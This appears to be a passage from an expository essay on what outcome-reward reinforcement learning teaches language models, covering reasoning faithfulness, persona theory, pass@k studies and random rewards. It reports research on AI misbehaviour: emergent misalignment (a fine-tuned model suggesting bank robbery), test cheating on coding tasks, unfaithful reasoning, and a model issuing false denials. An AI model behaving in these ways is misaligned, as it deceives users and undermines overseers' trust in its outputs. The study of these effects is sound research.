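where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Here each distribution has two outcomes, the final answer or something else. A CIR of zero means that the model was as sure of its answer before it wrote any reasoning as it was afterwards.

The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader could reach an answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers delete the answer from the text and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if GPT-4o-mini's two answers agree and 0 if they differ. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass it with steps missing.

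They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that already followed instructions, on 40 kinds of automatically checked puzzles. Accuracy generally improved, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy gained more than 50 percentage points. On a task that requires a series of matrix operations, for example, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate matrices.

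Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this version did as well as the reasoning version or slightly better. On tasks where either measure had ended high, the reasoning version scored 18 points higher. So on many of these puzzles the model learned to answer directly, and the reward did not favor writing useful steps.

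On eight tasks where the model reasoned poorly, the researchers had it imitate 64 worked explanations from a stronger model before RLVR. CIR reached about 0.4 after RLVR, compared with about 0.05 without the explanations. Adding CIR or SR to the reward also raised both measures without lowering accuracy.

These results are evidence against the idea that outcome rewards alone make a model reach its answer through its written reasoning. They are weaker evidence about premise 4, because a model that settles on its answer before it writes anything may have used a shortcut, or it may have represented the puzzle accurately in its activations and computed the answer there. CIR is low in both cases, so distinguishing them requires probes and interventions on the activations.

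### Questions that nobody checks

The formula for the optimum applies to one prompt at a time and does not cover prompts outside training. Answers to those prompts change only because the same weights produce every answer. Yang and colleagues' results show that this change can be large, since the facts in their test questions had never been rewarded in training. Training on one set of questions also improved answers on others. But there was no meaningful gain on SimpleQA, a set of obscure questions that the models had answered correctly about 5% of the time or less before training. With enough samples, the original models could also produce most of the answers that training had made more likely. The improvement that carried over to new questions was better access to facts the models had already learned from text.

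A model can improve on new questions even when its rewards favor wrong answers. He et al. trained a model separately on each of six problems where the answer that earned the most reward was usually wrong. The model still went from wrong to right on two other problems, because becoming more confident happened to favor the correct answer there. Two test problems are a small sample, but the result means that improvement on new problems can come from sharpening alone.

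All of these test questions have definite answers, but the argument's most ambitious claim is about tasks whose results can't be checked. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers. If competence spread easily from checked tasks to unchecked ones, the gap should be narrowing.

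However, the gap is indirect evidence about truth. A research paper can fail because its question is dull or its experiments are badly chosen, even if every sentence is accurate. Performance on open-ended tasks may also be improving, but more slowly, and some of that improvement may come from outcome feedback. A more direct test would compare how often copies A and B make false statements in open-ended work.

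## The view that post-training selects a persona

If copy A, trained with the correct answer key, makes fewer false statements in open-ended work than copy B, training may have made its outputs depend more closely on the facts. Training may instead have made the model write as a character who is careful about facts, and so is careful on every topic. Marks and colleagues develop the idea of a trained character into a general theory of post-training, which they call the persona selection model.

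### What the theory claims

Marks and colleagues use "persona" to mean any character that a network learns to simulate from its training text, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Pretraining teaches the network a distribution over personas. Chat training uses dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, and the network starts with many hypotheses about whether that character is helpful, rude or manipulative, for example. Each training example serves as evidence about the Assistant. If developers train the model to answer x with y, hypotheses on which the Assistant would say y gain weight and the others lose it. The result is still a distribution, which the prompt can shift further. Marks and colleagues recommend predicting how the finished system will behave by asking what the Assistant would do.

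They do not claim that the Assistant must be one consistent character or that the persona explains everything a chatbot does. They also allow that the network can stop generating text in that character altogether. For instance, some chatbots asked to repeat one word many times eventually lapse into text that resembles their pretraining data.

The theory allows post-training to teach new capabilities. No character in the pretraining text knows the syntax that Anthropic's models use to call tools, so the model has to learn it later. Marks and colleagues describe this as learning that the Assistant knows the syntax. They attribute strange errors, such as a chatbot's claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, to the network's limited abilities. Similarly, a novelist who is wrong about the boiling point of water will write a chemist who is wrong about it too.

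The theory therefore predicts what the Assistant will try to do, but not how often it will succeed. If outcome feedback taught a model to trace programs better than any programmer, one could say the model had learned that the Assistant is very good at tracing programs. This broad form of the theory is compatible with the argument that outcome feedback pulls outputs toward the truth, but a stricter thesis conflicts with that argument.

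### Fine-tuning as conditioning

On the strict thesis, which Marks and colleagues label "fine-tuning = conditioning", a trained model is still a predictor of text and has only updated its estimate of who is writing. Bayes' rule gives the update:

P(author | answers) ∝ P(author) · P(answers | author)

Take a base model that attributes answers to science questions to one of three authors. A casual poster is right 40% of the time, a student 70% and a specialist 95%. Before training, the model gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Developers then train it on ten correct answers, which we can treat as independent. The weights become

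casual poster: 0.6 × 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001

student: 0.3 × 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.0085

specialist: 0.1 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.0599

Dividing each weight by their sum gives the new probabilities.

| | Before training | After 1 correct answer | After 10 correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual poster | 60% | 44.0% | 0.1% |
| Student | 30% | 38.5% | 12.4% |
| Specialist | 10% | 17.4% | 87.5% |
| Chance of being right on a new question | 54.5% | 61.1% | 91.9% |

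Ten examples greatly improve the model's accuracy on new questions, even though it learns no science from them. So such an improvement can't by itself refute the strict thesis.

However, this gain has a limit. On a new question, the model's chance of being right is a weighted average of the three authors' chances, so it cannot exceed the best author's chance. More training on correct answers would move the model toward 95% but not past it. If the three authors would get a question right 1%, 2% and 4% of the time, the model could not exceed 4%. This limit applies to questions outside training, where only the estimate of who is writing carries over. The formula for the optimum under a drift penalty has no such limit, because it reweights the possible answers to one rewarded prompt.

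### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known evidence for persona selection is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave on a narrow task makes it behave badly elsewhere. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

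In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result and extended it to eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions with correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to nearly eliminate the misalignment in the model trained on insecure code.

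Conditioning could explain emergent misalignment. Suppose the base model assigns a careless programmer 100 times the probability of a saboteur, but a saboteur would put a security hole in 90% of tasks and a careless programmer in 30%. Each insecure example then triples the odds of a saboteur relative to a careless programmer. After five examples the saboteur is more than twice as likely, and the fine-tuning data has 6,000. If the two wrote security holes equally often, the odds would never change. Nobody had measured these rates in the training text beforehand, so the theory could also have explained a model that merely became careless, which makes emergent misalignment weaker evidence for the theory than it first appears.

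A follow-up experiment is stronger evidence for this view. Marks and colleagues report that training on the same answers no longer causes broad misalignment if the user's prompt explicitly requests insecure code. A helpful programmer would also write insecure code on request, so the answers no longer suggest that their author is malicious.

In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions, including factual ones, as if it were the nineteenth century. For example, it said that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. No training example concerned the number of states, and the bird names are unlikely to have erased what the model had learned about the other twelve. Its answer changed because it was now writing as someone from the nineteenth century.

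All of these models learned from written examples, but Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, using reinforcement learning with graders that rewarded inaccurate answers. It also became broadly misaligned, more so in a version without safety training. A reward carries much less information than a written answer, so the researchers suggest that the training drew on a representation the model already had. Some of the trained models referred to themselves as a "bad boy" or as "AntiGPT" in their written reasoning.

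### Characters inside the network

Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data and used it to compare the model's features before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers. Of the 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and added each one to the model's activations to see whether it caused misaligned answers. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.

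The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate. A feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. Some false statements therefore depend on a feature that encodes tone of voice rather than the fact in question.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four smaller open models. Fine-tuning on harmful advice made these models give misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. In one of them, adding a single feature raised the rate to 62% without this fine-tuning. The researchers then searched a million web documents for those that most activated such features and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language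 model wrote from the same material did.

This complicates the idea that any text by a villain makes the model more villainous. Defenders of persona selection can reply that an answer in the Assistant's place is evidence about the Assistant, while a story about a villain is not. However, the pairs, unlike the documents, were also phrased the way a language model writes, and Vetter and colleagues could not tell which difference mattered.

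Chen and colleagues (2025) took a simpler approach to finding traits, which they called persona vectors. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, the method needs only a description of a trait in words. Researchers collect responses that show the trait and responses that do not, and subtract one group's average activations from the other's:

v = mean(activations with the trait) − mean(activations without it)

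Adding a multiple of v strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Chen and colleagues found vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. System prompts, examples in the prompt and fine-tuning all moved the model along the same vectors. Marks and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning works like a prompt, by conditioning the model on who is speaking.

These directions seem to form early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors from pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 and found that even those from early checkpoints steered the fully post-trained 7-billion-parameter model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes read emotions from base models as accurately as from instruction-tuned ones. However, *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that the vector for a trait changed with the persona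 the model was playing, so a vector measured on the default Assistant may not work well with other personas.

The Assistant also has a precursor in the base model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. The main direction ran from fantastical characters to professional roles such as reviewer and consultant, with the default Assistant close to the professional end. They defined the Assistant axis as the default Assistant's average activation minus the average over the roles.

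Lu and colleagues then added this axis to the activations of two base models, which had no chat training, and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". With the axis added, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants and less often mentioned a religious purpose. They conclude that the Assistant mostly inherits from helpful human characters and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, in post-training.

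Post-training holds the model near this character only loosely. Conversations about coding kept the models close to the Assistant end of the axis, while emotional conversations and discussions of AI consciousness pulled them away from it. When the researchers pushed one model further away, it claimed a birthplace and years of professional experience.

Facts about the task could still play a larger role. In ordinary chats, the directions that separate roles account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the response. A representation of what a program does would be in that remaining variation.

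### Rewarding good traits

If bad behavior generalizes through a persona, good behavior might too. In a 2026 OpenAI study, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote synthetic conversations that test fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in twelve fields. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared it with a model trained with the same computing power on the usual data alone. The model with trait training did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

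In a stricter test, they trained a model only on conversations about health, and it still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On coding tasks that cannot be solved honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Training on the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness produced no significant improvement, so the conversations alone were not responsible. Greater caution explains part of the result but not most of it. The trait-trained model refused 24% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13% for the other model, but it scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only the requests both models answered.

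Persona selection predicts this pattern, since someone who is honest about medicine is probably honest about code. But the pattern would also appear if the model had learned a general habit of checking its claims, without adopting a character. The reward depended on written criteria for good conduct rather than on what happened in the world, so the study shows how far a rewarded trait spreads, not what outcome feedback does. A model can become more candid about a citation it can't verify without learning more about the subject.

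### Where conditioning fails

Marks and colleagues think the strict thesis is too strong, and they report some of the best evidence against it. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text of a human turn in which the human is about to toss a coin, cut off just before the result. If the coin lands heads, the model will calculate the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, one of its most preferred tasks, and if it lands tails, the model will write a program for poisoning a city's water supply, one of its least preferred. The model continued the text with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%.

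The researchers repeated this with 50 combinations of tasks and coin sides, and the model consistently favored the outcome it preferred. The base model typically gave each side about 50%. People of any character report heads about half the time when they report a fair coin toss, so selecting a persona from among them could not produce this result. Training had moved the model away from imitating people and also away from the truth about coins, so evidence that a model has stopped predicting human text does not show that it has started tracking the world.

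A modified version of the strict thesis is still tenable. Perhaps the Assistant's traits affect everything the network writes, including the human's lines, or perhaps the network now assigns higher probability to stories that go the way the Assistant would like. Both explanations keep the persona but give up the claim that the trained model simply predicts human text using a better estimate of who the author is.

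Post-trained models also contain some features that their base models lack. In one comparison that Marks and colleagues cite, these made up under 1% of all features. They often concern refusals, false information in the prompt or the format of the chat. A small number of features can still have a large effect, since a single feature was enough to make GPT-4o misaligned.

The share may also be an underestimate. Marks and colleagues warn that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than ones learned later, which would lead researchers to find inherited features more often. For example, Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona using a dictionary of features. They built the dictionary from pretraining text, so it would probably have missed a feature that post-training created and that rarely becomes active on such text.

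### How much a persona explains

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about what lies behind the Assistant. At one extreme, the network is a "shoggoth" (an alien creature from horror fiction) with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, the network resembles an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program, and any goals belong to the character. Outside the chat format, post-trained models mostly write like base models and show no consistent goals, which counts against the strongest shoggoth view. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given "Please write me a poem about cats" as plain text, it treated the request as part of a data file and completed the file.

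The router view lies between these extremes. On this view, post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing which character the model plays. Suppose a base model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play Alice and have her lie, or it could learn to switch to Bob, who would be telling the truth, whenever the Olympics come up. The user receives the same false denial either way, but if the model switches to Bob, a researcher who looked for a dishonest character in the activations would find none.

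A more fundamental objection is that strong reinforcement learning does not select among personas at all. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, an online essay, describes a model that has learned to predict rude Larry, polite Bob and honest Alice. Training the model to imitate good answers makes it less like Larry and more like Alice, but reinforcement learning favors whatever earns reward, including strategies that none of the three would use. As evidence, the essay reports that with enough reinforcement learning, a model's written reasoning becomes harder for people to read and less faithful to how it reached its answer, which would be unexpected if training only selected Alice. However, the essay gives no measurements and leaves open how much training it takes before the persona account stops being accurate.

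The way GRPO works gives the objection some support. If Larry, Bob and Alice all make the median slip, and the model makes it in some attempts but not others, the update lowers the slip's probability whichever of the three the model was imitating. Over thousands of problems, such updates could produce an author who makes none of the mistakes that all three share.

Marks and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behavior without a persona, as it did when networks learned to play Go at a superhuman level from random starting weights, with no human games to imitate. But they expect language models to reuse the characters they already have, because most post-training consists of conversations that a knowledgeable and helpful person could plausibly have written. They compare this reuse to evolution, which made wings and flippers out of the same forelimb. The comparison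 also shows that reuse can produce something new, since nobody could have predicted a flipper by choosing among the forelimbs that existed before it.

They add that the theory did not seem to become a worse predictor during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, though they base this on working with the models rather than on measurement. They expect larger training runs to allow more behavior that no persona explains. They are also unsure whether the theory predicts readable reasoning. A network might treat its reasoning as the Assistant's thoughts, which should sound like a person, or merely as a calculation that helps it write the Assistant's answer. Unreadable reasoning is therefore a problem for the strict thesis but not clearly one for the broad theory.

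### Being right where no author was

Researchers can use questions that experts got wrong to distinguish a model that has adopted a truthful expert persona from one that tracks the world. They can compare the model's score on these questions with the highest score that conditioning alone can reach.

Researchers could collect questions on which specialists shared a mistake until a later measurement corrected it, and remove every text reporting the correction from a base model's training data. They would then train one copy of the model on half of the questions, with rewards based on the measurements, and test it on the other half. Suppose the most reliable author in the training text would get only 4% of the test questions right. A model that had only changed its estimate of the author could score no higher than 4%, so a score of 30% would mean that training had done something else.

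However, the training text may contain a rare dissenter. Suppose one author in a million rejects the specialists' view and is right on half of these questions, while everyone else is right on 4%. Each correct answer multiplies the dissenter's odds by 12.5, so after six correct answers the dissenter is the most likely author. Selection alone could then easily produce a score of 30%. Drawing the questions from unrelated fields would help, because few people are right against the consensus in medicine, geology and software at once. But a model that tracks the world would then also have less to carry over from one question to the next. Before crediting the training with anything new, the researchers would have to sample the base model many times, under many prompts, to find out whether any author it can imitate already gives the right answers.

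## Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond what the base model could already do

Researchers sample base models many times to find out whether reinforcement learning has taught a model anything new. They distinguish two possible effects: elicitation, which raises the probability of solutions the base model can already sample, and acquisition, which lets the trained model solve problems the base model could not.

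Both effects raise pass@1, so researchers compare the two models at large k. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a p = 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1% at k = 1 and 92% at k = 256. If training raises p to 60%, pass@1 rises by 59 points, but pass@256 can rise by only 8. If p had started at 0, the same rise to 60% would lift pass@256 to nearly 100%. A gain therefore looks like acquisition if it persists at large k and like elicitation if it disappears.

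### Where the test fails

A model given many attempts can get some answers right by guessing. Many of these studies use AIME, an American mathematics competition where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would solve about 23% of its problems at least once in 256 attempts, and 64% in 1,024. On a yes-or-no question, at least one of ten random guesses would be right 99.9% of the time. Lucky guesses are less of a problem for code, since passing a full set of unit tests by luck is close to impossible.

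Finite sampling causes the opposite error, because repeated failure shows only that a model did not solve a problem within the number of samples drawn. A model that fails 128 times in a row may still have a success rate of up to about 2.3%, by the usual 95% bound. A language model also gives almost every string of tokens some tiny probability, so a base model would eventually write almost any solution if sampled long enough.

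Averages can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) sorts problems by whether they are solved by both models, only the base model, only the trained model or neither. A model that gains ten problems and loses ten others has the same pass@256 as before, although it now solves ten problems that the base model did not.

### Base models catch up

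*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made it standard to test models at large k, where k is the number of attempts a model gets at each problem. It compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and problems with images. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but as k grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models matched them and usually passed them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128.

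One of their training runs shows the pattern developing. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
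| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The last 300 training steps raised pass@1 by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 points on new problems, where pass@256 fell by more than 4 points.

Pass@256 can fall because training makes the model much more likely to solve some problems and much less likely to solve others. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%.

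The model trained with reinforcement learning also solved almost no problems that its base model did not. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model that had learned by imitating a stronger model's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, k.

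Later work has found the same pattern. Verma reports that in one run on Qwen3-14B, pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. But when the researchers continued a training run that seemed to have levelled off, accuracy rose from 30% to 41% over another 2,000 steps. They acknowledge that long training may add modest reasoning ability.

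### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

If base models catch up partly by guessing, a stricter test should separate base and RL-trained models again. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the written reasoning, or "chain of thought" (CoT), were correct. They call this measure CoT-Pass@K. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged the reasoning in each solution several times.

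They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it on 17,000 mathematics problems. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the stricter measure on AIME 2024 and 2025, up to k = 1,024. The gap was largest on the 2025 problems, which appeared too late to be in the base model's training data. The two models were much closer on easier benchmarks, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

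How could a reward for answers alone improve the reasoning? Wen and colleagues prove that GRPO favors correct reasoning on average if correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts reason correctly. These reach the right answer 90% of the time, and the rest do so 20% of the time. The mean reward is 0.27 and its standard deviation is about 0.44, so the average advantages are

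correct reasoning: (0.90 − 0.27) / 0.44 ≈ +1.4

flawed reasoning: (0.20 − 0.27) / 0.44 ≈ −0.2

The update favors correct reasoning even though the checker doesn't evaluate it. But the update stops once every answer in the group is correct, even if some of the reasoning is flawed. After 400 steps of the paper's own training run, about 30% of the correct answers to a typical mastered question still had flawed reasoning.

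The weak point is that the judge is an 8-billion-parameter model. A trained model may write in a way that makes its errors harder for the judge to detect, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Yue and colleagues had people read a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to the hardest AIME 2024 problems it had solved. They found a sound solution by the base model for five of the six problems they could judge, and by the trained model for four of six. These are too few problems to settle the matter, particularly for a larger model with a different training recipe.

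Guessing also can't explain the results on code, where the two groups disagree. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B beat its starting model on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, even at large k. That starting model had already been trained to imitate solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, so reinforcement learning had more to build on than it would in an ordinary base model.

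### Long solutions from short steps

A model can be capable of every step of a problem and still almost never finish it. If it gets each step right 30% of the time, it completes five steps with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If training raises the rate per step to 70%, the probability rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Making familiar steps more reliable can therefore turn a problem that looks impossible into one the model sometimes solves.

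Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this with four invented symbol systems, including one based on Enigma machine rotors and one on Rubik's Cube moves. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models only on one-step calculations and tested them on 800 calculations with two to five steps. Of the tasks that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, it could solve 22.6% at least one time in eight afterward, with an average success rate of about 60%. A model's accuracy on long tasks closely followed the product of its accuracies on the individual steps. Llama and Gemma also got worse at some steps they had already mastered.

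Wang and colleagues count this as a new capability, but in their own example that classification depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt fails 128 times in a row about 73% of the time. With 1,000 attempts, it would succeed at least once about 91% of the time, so the same improvement would count as elicitation.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that researchers should first measure how well the starting model performs the separate steps and how often it produces a whole solution, rather than ask in general whether reinforcement learning creates new capabilities. In its synthetic experiments, training on outcomes improved only models that already produced some complete solutions. Mastering the steps was not enough, but showing a model how to combine them made large gains possible afterwards. This is consistent with how GRPO works, since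 it makes no update when every attempt in a group fails.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled each model up to 256 times per problem to find problems it could barely solve or could not solve. They then had a stronger teacher model write solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve, trained the model to imitate those solutions, and trained it further with GRPO. They repeated this cycle three times with five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Average pass@256 on AIME and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a starting model had failed a problem in all 256 attempts, the trained models solved 226.

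The unchanged models would probably have solved some of those 226 problems in a second batch of samples, because a model with a 0.3% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails all 256 attempts nearly half the time. That is unlikely to explain the whole rise in average pass@256. However, the new solutions began with a teacher, and Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a teacher extends the range of problems a model can solve. The experiment is good evidence that post-training can produce acquisition, but weaker evidence that outcome feedback alone does so.

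### Changing four tokens in a hundred

A trained model's answer may differ from the base model's at only a few points. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how much those points matter in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, and its pass@1 on the 120 AIME problems of 2022–2025 rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model generate solutions, but substituted the trained model's most probable next token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised the base model's pass@1 to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training.

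The first word accounted for a surprising share of the gain. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised pass@1 to 13.2%. The later replacements added another 5.2 points. The benefit depended on both which tokens were inserted and where. When the researchers instead inserted the base model's own most probable token at the later positions, they gained only 1.5 points. Forcing the model to write "Wait" at fixed places, to imitate how the trained model often stops to check, cut pass@1 to 4.5%.

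The 4% figure does not measure how much reinforcement learning adds. These solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 choices, and each one changes the text from which the base model continues. A median function that returns the wrong element can differ from a correct one by only a few tokens, and most of the skill is knowing which tokens to change. The trained model also read the whole solution so far before making each choice. The experiment shows where in the text the gain occurs, but it does not measure how much computation produced it.

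The experiment also leaves open whether the base model could have made those choices. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish that training creates new paths. The results do show that the trained model's own pass@k can understate what it learned. At k = 256, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, but the combination solved 67.5%. The combination's lead over the trained model was statistically significant, while its lead over the base model narrowly missed significance.

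They also tested whether training merely makes a model favor answers that were already likely. A sampling method that strongly favors such answers did not consistently improve the base model's results on AIME, although it also left more solutions unfinished. On MATH-500, it raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% after reinforcement learning. Other researchers steer base models into reasoning by changing their activations, which bears on the same question.

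### Rewards from a coin toss

The clearest cases of elicitation come from rewards that contain no information about correctness. In a 2025 experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 after researchers trained it with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

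Random rewards should roughly cancel out over many updates. One explanation for why they didn't is GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how far one round of training can move a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 10% can rise only to 12%, whereas a token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. The rule therefore slightly favors what the model already does most. Qwen's mathematics models often reason by writing code, which works well for them, so doing it more often could raise their scores.

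A rival explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025. On a benchmark made to exclude problems the model had seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with random rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that the prompt format lowered the base model's starting score, so some of the apparent improvement may come from the model adjusting to the format.

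Neither explanation has been established. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are, and that the problems it used for training were not among Qwen's listed sources. This addresses the concern that Qwen had already seen the training problems, but not the concern that it had seen the test problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an early version of OLMo 2 with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The instruction could bring out useful behavior, which some of the random updates then reinforced.

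Whatever the mechanism, a random reward can't teach a model which answers are true, so most of the gain from correct rewards on this model and benchmark didn't require feedback on correctness. Studies that attribute an improvement to outcome feedback, including those that train agents to act in an environment, need a random-reward control.

### A proof that most experts did not expect

All of these experiments used small or medium-sized models on problems with known answers. A result from November 2026 involved a large model and an open problem, the exponent of matrix multiplication. This exponent, written ω, describes how the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows with n. The schoolbook method takes about n³ operations. Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81 in 1969, and decades of further work brought the exponent to about 2.371. Because the product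 has n² entries, ω can't be below 2. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described an exponent of two as the goal of the field, and many researchers expected it to be the true value.

OpenAI's AI-generated proof, released on November 24, shows that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that the company had published the method that achieves this exponent in October. Several mathematicians have since re-proved that the method achieves 9/4, and Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, has written up the result with an explicit algorithm. The November paper proves that no algorithm has a smaller exponent. It assumes that one does and uses it to repeatedly compress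 a network that tests whether the items in a list are all different. The compressed network would be smaller than another proof allows, so no such algorithm can exist. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the paper's bound requires at least 500 million multiplications or divisions to compute the 100 million entries of the product. The value of the exponent has a formal proof in Lean.

A system that repeated what most specialists believed would have answered 2. So the result counts against the idea that a model's outputs can never go beyond what the people who wrote its training text believed. It counts less against the idea that the model imitates a mathematician, because mathematicians publish proofs that overturn expectations, and one who had found this proof would also write 9/4. The October result had also identified 9/4 as a value worth trying to prove optimal.

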